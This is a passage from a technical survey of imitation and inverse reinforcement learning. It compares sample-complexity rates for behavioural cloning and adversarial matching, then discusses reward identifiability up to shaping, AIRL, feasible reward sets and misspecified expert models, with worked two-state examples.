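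To turn this into a bound on reward, they use the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once during an episode. The loss is at most $R$ times this probability. Until the first disagreement, both have taken the same actions and so visited the same states with the same probabilities. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, and errors measured on the expert's runs carry over to the learner's without growing. The final bound is

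$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

which does not contain $H$.

The result has three conditions. The class $\Pi$ must contain the expert's policy (realizability). The total reward $R$ must stay bounded as episodes get longer, and if it grows like $H$, so does the loss. Finally, $\log|\Pi|$ must not grow with the horizon. This holds when the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as in a neural network policy. If the learner fits a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ is proportional to $H$, and with rewards of up to 1 per step the quadratic dependence on $H$ returns. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) nonetheless describes the result as matching the best possible rate, even among methods that can query the expert.

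A stochastic expert takes more data to copy. The loss falls like $\sqrt{\sigma_E^2\log|\Pi|/N}$, plus a smaller term, where $\sigma_E^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices make its total reward vary. Halving the loss takes four times as many runs, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert.

Foster and colleagues also proved lower bounds. They built a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and rewards of up to 1 per step, in which every algorithm loses at least a constant times $H/N$. This holds even if the algorithm knows the dynamics, can query the expert and can easily recover from mistakes. For stochastic experts, a similar construction gives a loss of order $\sqrt{\sigma_E^2/N}$ with probability at least 1/8.

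In experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the loss, scaled to keep the expert's total reward fixed, did not grow noticeably with the horizon. The imitator had the same network architecture as the expert, which guaranteed realizability, but there is no such guarantee when the expert is a person.

### The rates side by side

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state the known rates on a common scale by bounding the total reward of an episode by 1. This makes $\varepsilon$ the permitted loss as a fraction of the largest possible return. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

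| Method | Expert runs | Episodes in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular cloning, deterministic expert | $H\lvert S\rvert/\varepsilon$ | none |
| Tabular matching (MB-TAIL), deterministic expert | $H^{1/2}\lvert S\rvert/\varepsilon$ | $H\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Cloning, general class, deterministic expert | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ | none |
| Cloning, general class, stochastic expert | $\sigma_E^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | none |
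| Model-free matching (OPT-AIL), general class | $\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2d_E\log(\lvert\mathcal R\rvert\lvert\mathcal Q\rvert)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Model-based matching (MB-AIL), general class | $\sigma_E^2\log\lvert\mathcal R\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2d_E\log\lvert\mathcal P\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ |

The learner considers a class $\mathcal R$ of rewards, a class $\mathcal Q$ of Q-functions and a class $\mathcal P$ of transition models. For matching, $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's total reward under the worst reward in $\mathcal R$, and $\sigma^2$ is the largest such variance over all policies considered. The eluder dimension $d_E$ measures how long new state-action pairs can keep revealing errors in a model that fits all the earlier ones.

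The first row looks worse than the third only because it allows a different policy at each step, which makes $\log|\Pi|$ equal to $H|S|\log|A|$. In that setting, no offline method can improve on $H|S|/\varepsilon$, so the improvement to $\sqrt H$ in the second row comes from interaction.

MB-AIL is Li and colleagues' own algorithm. In each round, it runs the current policy and picks a reward that favours the expert's data over the learner's, using an online-learning method that accounts for all earlier rounds. It then keeps every transition model that fits the recorded transitions nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the model from this set and the policy that together give the highest predicted reward. This optimism leads the learner to explore where the models' predictions differ. The output is an even mixture of the policies from all rounds.

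### Paying for policies or paying for rewards

Cloning must identify the expert's policy in $\Pi$, so the data it needs grows with $\log|\Pi|$. Matching only has to estimate the expert's average return under each candidate reward. For one reward, the average over $N$ expert runs is off by about $\sigma_E/\sqrt N$. Keeping the error small for all the rewards multiplies this by about $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|}$. Setting the result equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $N$ gives the demonstration rate in the last row. The learner finds out how to earn the reward by interacting with the environment, which requires no demonstrations. With only one candidate reward, the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no expert. Li and colleagues place SPOIL, the offline method of Moulin and colleagues, between cloning and matching, since a class of Q-functions is generally larger than the class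 of rewards.

Consider a world with $H=100$, 20 states, two actions and random transitions. The expert is deterministic, and the learner knows that the reward is one of ten candidates. Since returns lie between 0 and 1, their variance is at most 1/4. With all constants set to one, the leading terms give these numbers of expert runs:

| Method | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
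| Cloning, one rule for all steps | 140 | 1,400 |
| Cloning, a separate rule for each step | 14,000 | 139,000 |
| Matching, ten candidate rewards | 58 | 5,800 |

At the looser tolerance matching needs the fewest runs. At the tighter one, cloning with a single rule needs fewer. A deterministic expert reveals its choice in a state the first time it visits, however random the transitions are. Matching has to average out the randomness of the transitions, so its requirement grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, unless the dynamics are deterministic too. (With Foster and colleagues' explicit constants and $\delta=0.05$, the 140 becomes about 1,400, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the numbers themselves.)

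By the tabular rates, at $\varepsilon=0.1$ matching reduces the number of expert runs from 20,000 to 2,000, but it needs about eight million episodes of interaction with the environment. This tradeoff may be worthwhile in a fast simulator, but running that many episodes on a physical robot is infeasible.

Li and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs on the order of $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations on their hardest problems, which matches MB-AIL's rate except for the factor $\log|\mathcal R|$. They also describe MB-AIL's interaction rate as optimal when demonstrations are few, but their lower bound on interactions gives this claim little support. The bound is proportional to $e^{-N}/\varepsilon^2$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and the same theorem requires $N$ to be of order $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. With $\sigma^2=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.005$, $N$ is about 4,000,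 which makes the bound effectively zero.

A neural-network version of MB-AIL did well on three simulated robots, with scores averaged over three seeds. On Humanoid it scored 5,816 against the expert's 5,885, while OPT-AIL scored 2,014, GAIL 1,614 and cloning 343. On Hopper and Walker it was about level with OPT-AIL.

### Why one demonstration can be enough

None of these rates explains how adversarial methods can learn to walk from a single demonstration. Xu and colleagues studied this with a method that minimises the L1 distance between occupancies at each step. They trained this method and behavioural cloning on one expert run in Hopper, then measured how far each fell short of the expert's return.

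| Horizon | Cloning | Matching |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

Cloning worked fine on short episodes but failed badly on long ones, even after allowing for the larger total reward. This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' theorem, because with one run and a large network, their bound exceeds $R$ and so holds however badly cloning performs.

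The L1 bound doesn't explain why matching succeeds either. In a 20-state toy world with $H=1000$ and one demonstration, the summed estimation error was 1,895 out of a possible 2,000, but the matching policy lost only 0.71 of a total reward of 1,000, while cloning lost 999.

Xu and colleagues trace the reason to the structure of the task. When a walking robot takes a wrong action, it falls and stays down, a state that never appears in the expert's demonstrations. Their example has two good states, 1 and 2, and a bad state that the agent can't leave. Episodes last two steps and begin in either good state with equal probability. The expert's action leads to each good state half the time, while the other action leads to the bad state. The expert gives two demonstrations, and both happen to start in state 1. Cloning has no data for state 2 at the first step, so it picks an action there at random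 and makes a mistake there in a quarter of all episodes.

A matching learner that takes the expert's action in that unseen state with probability $\beta$ has a total mismatch of $2-\beta$. The first step contributes 1 whatever $\beta$ is. The second step contributes $1-\beta$, because a wrong action leads to the bad state, where the expert never goes. The total is smallest at $\beta=1$, so the learner recovers the right action without having seen it demonstrated in that state. In worlds of this kind, the learner can go wrong only at the last step, where a wrong action has no later effect for matching to penalize. Its loss is therefore at most a constant, however long the episode is.

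The argument requires actions to have consequences that the learner can predict, and Xu and colleagues assumed known transitions. In worlds where every state leads only to itself, whatever the agent does, matching gains nothing from the dynamics and can even do worse than cloning. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in either of two such states, but by chance four of ten demonstrations start in state 1 and six in state 2. The learner spends half its time in state 1, compared with 40% in the demonstrations. The excess counts as mismatch whichever action the learner takes, so it can take the wrong action for a fifth of its time in state 1 without increasing the mismatch. Cloning copies the correct action, because all four demonstrations in state 1 show it.

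### When it helps to ask the expert

Interacting with the environment is different from querying the expert about new states, though papers call both "online" imitation. Foster and colleagues proved lower bounds showing that queries can't improve on cloning in general when the three conditions hold. They also found special cases where queries help. In one, the expert's behaviour is very complicated at the first step, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second. An offline learner must learn the complicated behaviour, while a learner that can query the expert only has to learn the correction.

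Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when the conditions fail. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* attributes the benefit of querying the expert to the expert being outside the learner's policy class, rather than to long horizons. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues replace the assumption about the policy class. Their algorithm, OVI, needs only a class of functions that contains the expert's Q-function. It measures the learner's loss in the states that the learner visits, and uses the expert's Q-function to evaluate the learner's actions. SPOIL used the states that the expert visits and the learner's Q-function, so it had to represent the Q-function of every policy.

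They also proved that this assumption alone isn't enough for offline methods. Without a stronger one, the number of demonstrations must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy class. Knowing only a class that contains the true reward is a still weaker assumption, and in general it isn't enough even with queries. This doesn't conflict with MB-AIL's rate, because Li and colleagues also assume a known class that contains the true dynamics. In experiments with an expert network of width 64, OVI's advantage over cloning, DAgger and SPOIL was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The theoretical number of queries for OVI grows like $H^5/\varepsilon^4$, which is too large to guide practice.

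Noise in the expert's actions is another reason to query the expert. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, suppose that the expert takes a random action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and require the learner to do as well as the expert would without the noise. Offline learning then needs a number of runs proportional to $(1-\eta)^{-H}/\varepsilon$, because long runs without a mistake are rare. With queries, the number grows like $H^2/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, for $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the offline number is smaller at 10% noise but tens of thousands of times larger at 20%.

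### Learning from states alone

If the demonstrations don't show the expert's actions, the learner has to interact with the environment. In the two-state world, suppose the actions are two unlabelled buttons. Even with a perfect record of the expert's movements, the learner can't know which button leads to B without trying them.

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, made this precise for linear MDPs. The learner sees only the features on which the reward depends, such as the state. Its algorithm adjusts the reward weights by gradient steps, while a reinforcement-learning method with exploration bonuses learns the policy. Write $H$ for $1/(1-\gamma)$, $d$ for the number of features and $W$ for the largest allowed size of the reward weights. For an error $\varepsilon$ in total reward,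 the algorithm needs about

$$\frac{W^2H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{expert samples and}\ \frac{d^3H^{9/2}\log|A|}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{episodes.}$$

They also proved that at least $dH^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are necessary, up to a constant, even with unlimited expert data. At $\gamma=0.99$, with a permitted loss of 0.1 per step, this lower bound is about $100d$ episodes, while the upper bound is about ten million times $d^3\log|A|$. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is settled, but the number of episodes needed when the actions are missing could lie anywhere between the two bounds.

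### Several agents

With several agents, the usual standard is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Bergerault and colleagues measure failure by the Nash gap, the most any one agent could gain by such a change. They show that a learner can match the occupancies of an expert equilibrium exactly and still have a Nash gap proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest order possible.

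The difficulty comes from states that the experts never visit. Suppose two players each earn 0.6 per step if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The experts cooperate, but each would defect forever after any defection. This threat makes cooperation an equilibrium at $\gamma=0.99$, but the demonstrations never show the threat. A learned pair that always cooperates has the same occupancies as the experts, yet either player could defect at every step without punishment and earn a discounted total of 100 instead of 60. Behaviour in unvisited states matters in a game because another player's deviation can lead to those states, whereas a single agent following its own policy never reaches them.

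If the experts visit every state, matching all state-action frequencies determines their policies in every state, so the Nash gap is zero. Matching only the state frequencies is still not enough. Bergerault and colleagues constructed a cooperative game with three states in which two pairs of policies have the same state frequencies, but one pair earns 2/3 per step and the other earns −1.

One guarantee assumes that each expert's policy is the best response to anything the others might do. With $n$ agents, the Nash gap is then of order $n\epsilon_{BC}/(1-\gamma)^2$. For two agents and $\gamma=0.99$, an action error $\epsilon_{BC}$ of 0.01 makes this expression 200, which is already the largest gap possible when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

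## Whether the recovered reward is the expert's

A learner with unlimited demonstrations can match the expert's occupancies exactly and still have the wrong cost. Nothing in the original environment will reveal the mistake, because the wrong cost explains everything the expert does there. The mistake matters when someone reuses the cost after the environment has changed. Cao and colleagues connect this to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique in economics, which warned that patterns in past behaviour may not hold after a policy changes. Predicting what people will do under the new policy requires knowing what they want.

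### Every cost that fits

The softmax policy satisfies $c+\gamma PV-V=\log\frac1\pi$, where $V$ is the soft value function. Solving for the cost gives

$$c(s,a)=\log\frac{1}{\pi_E(a|s)}+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Any cost that makes the expert soft-optimal must have this form. Conversely, every choice of $V$ gives a cost that makes the expert soft-optimal. Substituting the cost into the soft value equation turns the right side into $-\log\sum_a\pi_E(a|s)\,e^{-V(s)}$, which equals $V(s)$. The equation has only one solution, so $V$ is the soft value function and $\pi_E$ is the softmax policy. Cao and colleagues proved this for any expert who gives every action positive probability.

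With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a cost has $nk$ entries, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. This leaves $n$ unknowns, one value per state. One of them corresponds to adding a constant to the cost, which never affects behaviour, but the other $n-1$ can affect it.

The terms in $V$ are potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Along any run, the discounted sum of $V(s)-\gamma V(s')$ telescopes to $V$ at the starting state, so no policy can change the total. The flat costs that appeared repeatedly in the linear programs are shaping terms. For example, the costs 1, 2, 0 and −1 come from $V=2$ in A and $V=0$ in B.

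Three costs from this family explain the expert's behavior in the running example equally well. The first sets $V=0$, so it assigns 0.29 to the expert's usual action in each state and 1.39 to the other. The second assigns $2\log3$ to being in A, and the third is the cost that dual ascent found when it matched all four pairs. Suppose the two actions swap effects, so "stay" moves the agent to the other state and "switch" keeps it where it is. The last column gives the share of discounted time that a softmax planner spends in A after this swap.

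| Cost | A, stay | A, switch | B, stay | B, switch | Time in A | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On actions | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.39 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| On the state | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 | 0 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| From dual ascent | 0.66 | −0.22 | −0.66 | 0.22 | 62.5% | 83.0% |

The agent with the action cost chooses the same actions as before, which now keep it in A. The agent with the state cost changes its actions and still goes to B. If the expert actually dislikes A, planning with the action cost loses $2.20\times0.25=0.55$ per step.

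Shaping prevents this by leaving optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment, but only if $s'$ is the state the agent actually reaches. In a cost table indexed by state and action, the shaping terms are computed from the old transitions. Switching out of A used to lead to B, so the shaping term there is $V(A)-\frac12V(B)=1.91$. After the swap, the same action leads back to A and the term should be 0.81, but the table still contains 1.91.

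### Watching the expert in a second setting

A second set of demonstrations can distinguish the costs. The action cost is wrong if the expert still goes to B after the swap, and the state cost is wrong if it still presses the same buttons. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments determine the cost up to a constant when the only shaping terms they share are constants.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the same two-expert setting, and its test is a matrix rank. Let $E$ be the matrix that copies each state's value to all of its actions. The columns of $E-\gamma P$ then span the shaping terms of an environment with transitions $P$, and the condition is

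$$\text{rank}\,\big[E-\gamma P^0,\ \ E-\gamma P^1\big]=2|S|-1.$$

In the two-state world with and without the swap, the rank is 3, as required.

Changing the discount factor can also distinguish the two costs. An expert with the action cost moves to B with probability 0.75 at any discount factor. An expert with the state cost does so with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma d})$, where $d=2\log3$, which rises from 0.75 at $\gamma=0.5$ to 0.88 at $\gamma=0.9$. An experimenter could in principle vary $\gamma$ by making interruptions more or less likely, since $1-\gamma$ can stand for the chance that a run ends after each step.

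Deadlines provide similar information. Suppose the task ends after two decisions and the final state carries no cost. At the last decision, an expert with the state cost has no reason to prefer either action, while an expert with the action cost still has its three-to-one preference. Cao and colleagues gave exact conditions for identifying a cost from a fixed-length task when the cost does not change over time, the terminal reward is known and the learner sees the policy at every step.

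### Nearly identical settings

The rank test assumes perfect knowledge of both policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that passing the test guarantees little with finite data. Its example has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action in the bad state has an effect of size $\beta$ on it.

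The rank condition holds for any positive $\beta$. But when $\beta$ is tiny, both experts act almost at random, so the opposite of the true reward explains their behavior nearly as well. The two rewards lead to different behavior in a third environment, where one action leaves the good state and the other keeps the agent there. According to the soft value equations with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, an agent leaves the good state 34% of the time with the true reward and 64% of the time with the reversed reward.

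Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment's shaping terms form a linear subspace, and all of these subspaces contain the constants, so the smallest angle between any two is zero. The next one, $\theta_2$, measures how differently the two environments disguise the same cost. If each expert is optimal for the recovered reward up to an error $\hat\varepsilon$, then in any new environment the agent's loss under the true reward is at most

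$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the entropy term and the problem. For the two-state world and its swapped version, $\theta_2$ is about 53 degrees. Observing the expert at discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 instead would give an angle of about 15 degrees, so small errors in the estimated policies would do more damage. Cao and colleagues had already warned that their result needs a well-conditioned system of equations in practice.

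The bound's constants are discouragingly large, even for a small problem. With two states, two actions, rewards of up to 1, an entropy weight of 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound multiplies $\hat\varepsilon$ by about $8\times10^{14}$, before counting the factors that don't depend on the kind of entropy. Using Tsallis-1/2 entropy instead reduces this to about $10^9$. Both figures are worst cases, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far they can be improved.

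In their gridworld experiments, two experts faced winds from different directions. Stronger winds made the experts' environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to a new wind direction and to a windless grid with the actions shifted. A second theorem shows that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments whose shaping terms are close to the original ones, as they are when the transition probabilities have changed only slightly.

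### Costs on states alone, and AIRL

With only one environment, a learner can narrow the family of costs by assuming that the cost doesn't depend on the action. In the two-state world, the two actions in A have equal costs only if $V(A)-V(B)=2\log3$, and B gives the same condition. The state cost in the table is therefore the only solution, up to a constant.

Most policies have no solution. If the expert still left A with probability 3/4 but stayed in B with probability 0.9, A would require a difference of $2\log3$ and B a difference of $4\log3$. A failure like this shows that the assumption is wrong, but a solution can exist even when the assumption is false. The running example has a solution even if the expert's true cost depends on its actions, and a learner that then uses the state cost loses the same 0.55 per step after the swap.

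Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018, builds this assumption into a GAIL-style discriminator. With $D$ as the probability that a pair came from the learner, AIRL sets

$$D=\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)+e^{-f}},\qquad f=c(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

Two networks represent $c$ and $V$. When the learner matches the expert, $D$ is 1/2 as in GAIL, but here that means $f=\log\frac1{\pi_E(a|s)}$, so the cost does not become constant. Training has then split this action cost into a state cost and a shaping term, and AIRL keeps the state cost for use elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, recall that Fu and colleagues considered using the log-probabilities as the reward, but they added their assumptions because that reward could fail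 in new environments.

The split is unique only in some environments. Fu and colleagues required the environment to be "decomposable", meaning that a chain of links connects every pair of states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state. A job fails this condition if day and night shifts alternate regardless of what the worker does. In such a job, adding 1 to the cost of every day shift and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from the cost of every night shift changes no decision.

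Cao and colleagues criticised the original statement for leaving the role of the actions unclear. For example, an environment with only one action may be decomposable, even though watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward. They proved that the condition is necessary and sufficient when transitions are deterministic, or when each state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states.

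Kang and colleagues point out that AIRL's proof covers only deterministic transitions. When transitions are random, $f$ depends on which next state occurs but the expert's action probability does not, so there is generally no perfect fit. They also argue that adversarial methods can't support predictions about changed environments, because they identify rewards only up to transformations that leave the policy unchanged. That claim is too broad, because if the true cost depends only on the state and Cao and colleagues' conditions hold, the cost is determined up to a constant.

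However, a theorem about the perfect discriminator is weak evidence about the trained one. In the trust-region study, AIRL's rewards lost most of their effectiveness when used to train new policies, even in the original environment.

### Limits and other kinds of randomness

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that identifying the reward up to shaping depends on a regulariser, such as Shannon entropy, whose gradient becomes infinite as any action's probability approaches zero. Such a regulariser gives every action a positive probability, so one can infer from the policy how much worse each action is than the best one.

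They illustrate this with one state and two actions worth 0 and 2. With Shannon entropy, the expert takes the better action 88% of the time, and the log-odds equal the reward difference of 2. With a squared-norm penalty of the right size, the expert always takes the better action. The worse action could then be worth 0 or any lower amount, and the learner would observe the same behavior. Sparse Tsallis entropy has the same weakness.

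An active limit on behaviour also hides information about the reward. Suppose the entropy-regularised expert would take the better action 88% of the time, but a limit holds it to 75%. A learner that doesn't account for the limit infers a reward difference of $\log3$, about 1.1, and its agent will still choose the better action 75% of the time after the limit is lifted. If the learner does account for the limit, it can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.1.

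The 2023 paper also shows that a learner must identify the reward up to a constant to guarantee the right behaviour after any small change in the dynamics and under any new limits. One expert in one environment isn't enough to identify it this precisely if the reward may be any table. Restricting the reward to known features can be enough, if no combination of those features coincides with a shaping term or with the quantity under the limit.

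### Keeping the whole set

When no further assumption is justified, the learner can keep the whole feasible reward set. For a deterministic expert who minimises cost exactly, this set contains every shaping term plus any non-negative extra cost on the actions the expert avoids, so it has as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. For a softmax expert, it has only as many dimensions as there are states. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from assuming how the expert randomises, before the learner assumes anything about the expert's reward.

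Linear programs can describe the set for an exact or nearly optimal expert, with some slack for sampling error, but deploying an agent still requires a single policy. Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods for choosing one into three groups. Many methods pick any reward in the set and rely on it generalising. Others protect against the worst reward in a bounded part of the set, which can be overcautious and is generally hard to compute. A third group minimises the average loss over the set.

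A policy's loss under a given reward is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return. The best achievable return doesn't depend on the policy, and the policy's own return is linear in the reward, so minimising the average loss over rewards is the same as planning for the average reward, or centroid.

The answer depends on how the averaging weights the rewards. A common choice weights all rewards between −1 and 1 equally, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others before anyone has seen a demonstration. They bound the value function and the advantages (how much better or worse each action is than the optimal value of its state) instead of the reward, which removes the bias in the original environment. The centroids then have simple formulas:

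| Model of the expert | Centroid reward |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 for the expert's action in each visited state, 0 for the others |
| Softmax with entropy in the objective | $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ |
| Softmax over ordinary optimal Q-values | $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\max_{a'}\log\pi_E(a'\mid s)$ |

The second row is the action cost with its sign reversed. Under these weights, $V$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so it averages to zero. After the swap in the two-state world, an agent planning for this centroid without an entropy bonus would stay in A forever.

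Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test on a 10 by 10 grid, where one expert moved right for a few cells and stopped. In the new environment, the arrow actions had the opposite effects. The centroid's policy tended to replay the expert's actions, and so did the policy whose state-action occupancies were closest to the expert's. The main difference was that the centroid treats all visited states equally, while matching occupancies gives more weight to the states the expert visited most. The simulations show how the method behaves, but they can't show whether replaying the actions was right, because the demonstrations are also compatible with the opposite answer.

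The two-state world shows the same resemblance. After the swap, a learner that matched the expert's occupancies as closely as possible, in Euclidean distance, would spend 82.5% of its time in A. A learner that matched only the *state* frequencies would spend 62.5% of its time there, like the agent with the state cost. So occupancy matching doesn't avoid the choice between costs, because deciding which frequencies to match in a new environment is the same kind of assumption as deciding what the cost may depend on.

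The centroid is at least easy to estimate offline, because it needs no transition model. For an optimal deterministic expert, the learner recovers it exactly once the data include every state the expert visits. The softmax version needs more data. In the two-state world, the guarantee requires about 284,000 two-step demonstrations to estimate every entry to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

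The feasible set can also combine data from demonstrators who are all suboptimal. For each demonstrator $k$, Kim and colleagues specify an error $\epsilon^k$, the most its return may fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its specified error. This requires no model of how the demonstrators make mistakes.

More data can only shrink the set of possible rewards, as long as the declared errors are large enough. If they are too small, the set excludes the true reward. The running example's expert falls 7/32 short of optimal when the reward is 1 for staying in B, so declaring an error of 5/32 would exclude that reward even if it were the right one.

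Kim and colleagues proved that the set is accurate under either of two conditions. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators is close to the optimal policy and their declared errors are small. The second is that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's declared error is tight enough to rule that reward out. The second condition doesn't require any demonstrator to be nearly optimal, and demonstrators who each know a different part of the task can satisfy it together.

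"Recovery" here means only that the optimal policy is optimal, or nearly so, under every reward left in the set. A constant reward always meets this condition, so Kim and colleagues select the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy.

The experiments used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals. In one, each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. The table gives the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward (lower is better), averaged over 20 maps. The comparison method is a maximum-entropy estimator that treats all demonstrators as equally reliable.

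| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One, knowing one portal | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, each knowing a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The maximum-entropy method fits the pooled behaviour, and at any portal nineteen of the twenty demonstrators behave as if it weren't there. The feasible set isn't determined by what most demonstrators do, so one competent demonstrator at each portal can be enough.

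A language-model experiment showed the same pattern. Five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to score responses. With all five demonstrators, it scored the correct response above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32% across the experiment, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

The main practical obstacle is choosing the declared errors. When they are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. This requires a measure of good performance that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

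### When the model of the expert is wrong

All the identification results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns costs into behaviour. Human behaviour does not exactly fit any of the standard models, such as exact optimality and the two softmax models. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate examined how far a demonstrator can depart from these models before the inferred reward becomes wrong.

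Even confusing the two softmax models can make a learner infer a preference the expert doesn't have. In the earlier example, three routes are equally good and two of them begin on the same road. A traveller who applies a softmax to ordinary Q-values takes the shared road half the time, while one with entropy in its objective takes it two thirds of the time, ignoring discounting. A learner that assumes the second model but observes the first traveller concludes that the shared road's reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, lower than the other road's.

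A wrong discount factor changes the size of the inferred cost. If the learner assumes $\gamma=0.9$ for the running example's expert, whose true discount factor is 0.5, it infers a state cost of 1.22 instead of 2.20. It still identifies A as the worse state, which is enough for a planner with no entropy bonus in this world. A designer who needs only the ranking of policies can tolerate errors like this one, but some other errors change the ranking.

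The recovered reward can be the reverse of the expert's if the expert has false beliefs about what its actions do. Suppose the expert wants to be in A but wrongly believes that "stay" changes the state and "switch" preserves it. It usually presses "switch" in A, expecting to remain there, and "stay" in B, expecting to return to A. Its behaviour is identical to that of an expert who dislikes A and understands the controls. The learner therefore infers a cost of $2\log3$ for A when the true cost is $2\log3$ for B, and more demonstrations only increase its confidence in the wrong answer.

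Defenders of IRL have several replies. One is that small departures from soft optimality do limited harm. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 results still hold when the experts are not exactly soft-optimal, with an added error term for their suboptimality. The resulting bound is useful for an expert who is slightly suboptimal, but not for the confused expert, whose loss of 0.55 per step under its true cost is too large.

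A second environment also lets the learner check the model. In the two-state world, two environments give four observed odds for three unknown cost differences, so one equation is left over. If no single cost satisfies all four, the learner knows that some assumption is false. But the confused expert passes this check if it believes the swapped description in both environments. It then presses the same buttons in both, the action cost fits perfectly, and the learner concludes that the expert likes those buttons.

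Feasible sets with declared errors don't require a softmax model, but they give a less definite answer. On a scale where each step in the preferred state earns 1, the confused expert earns 5/8 when it could have earned 1. A declared error of 3/8 therefore keeps the true reward in the set, but it also keeps the opposite reward, under which the same behaviour falls only 1/8 short of the best possible. To tell the two apart, the learner would need evidence about what the expert believed the buttons did, which the record of states and actions doesn't contain.
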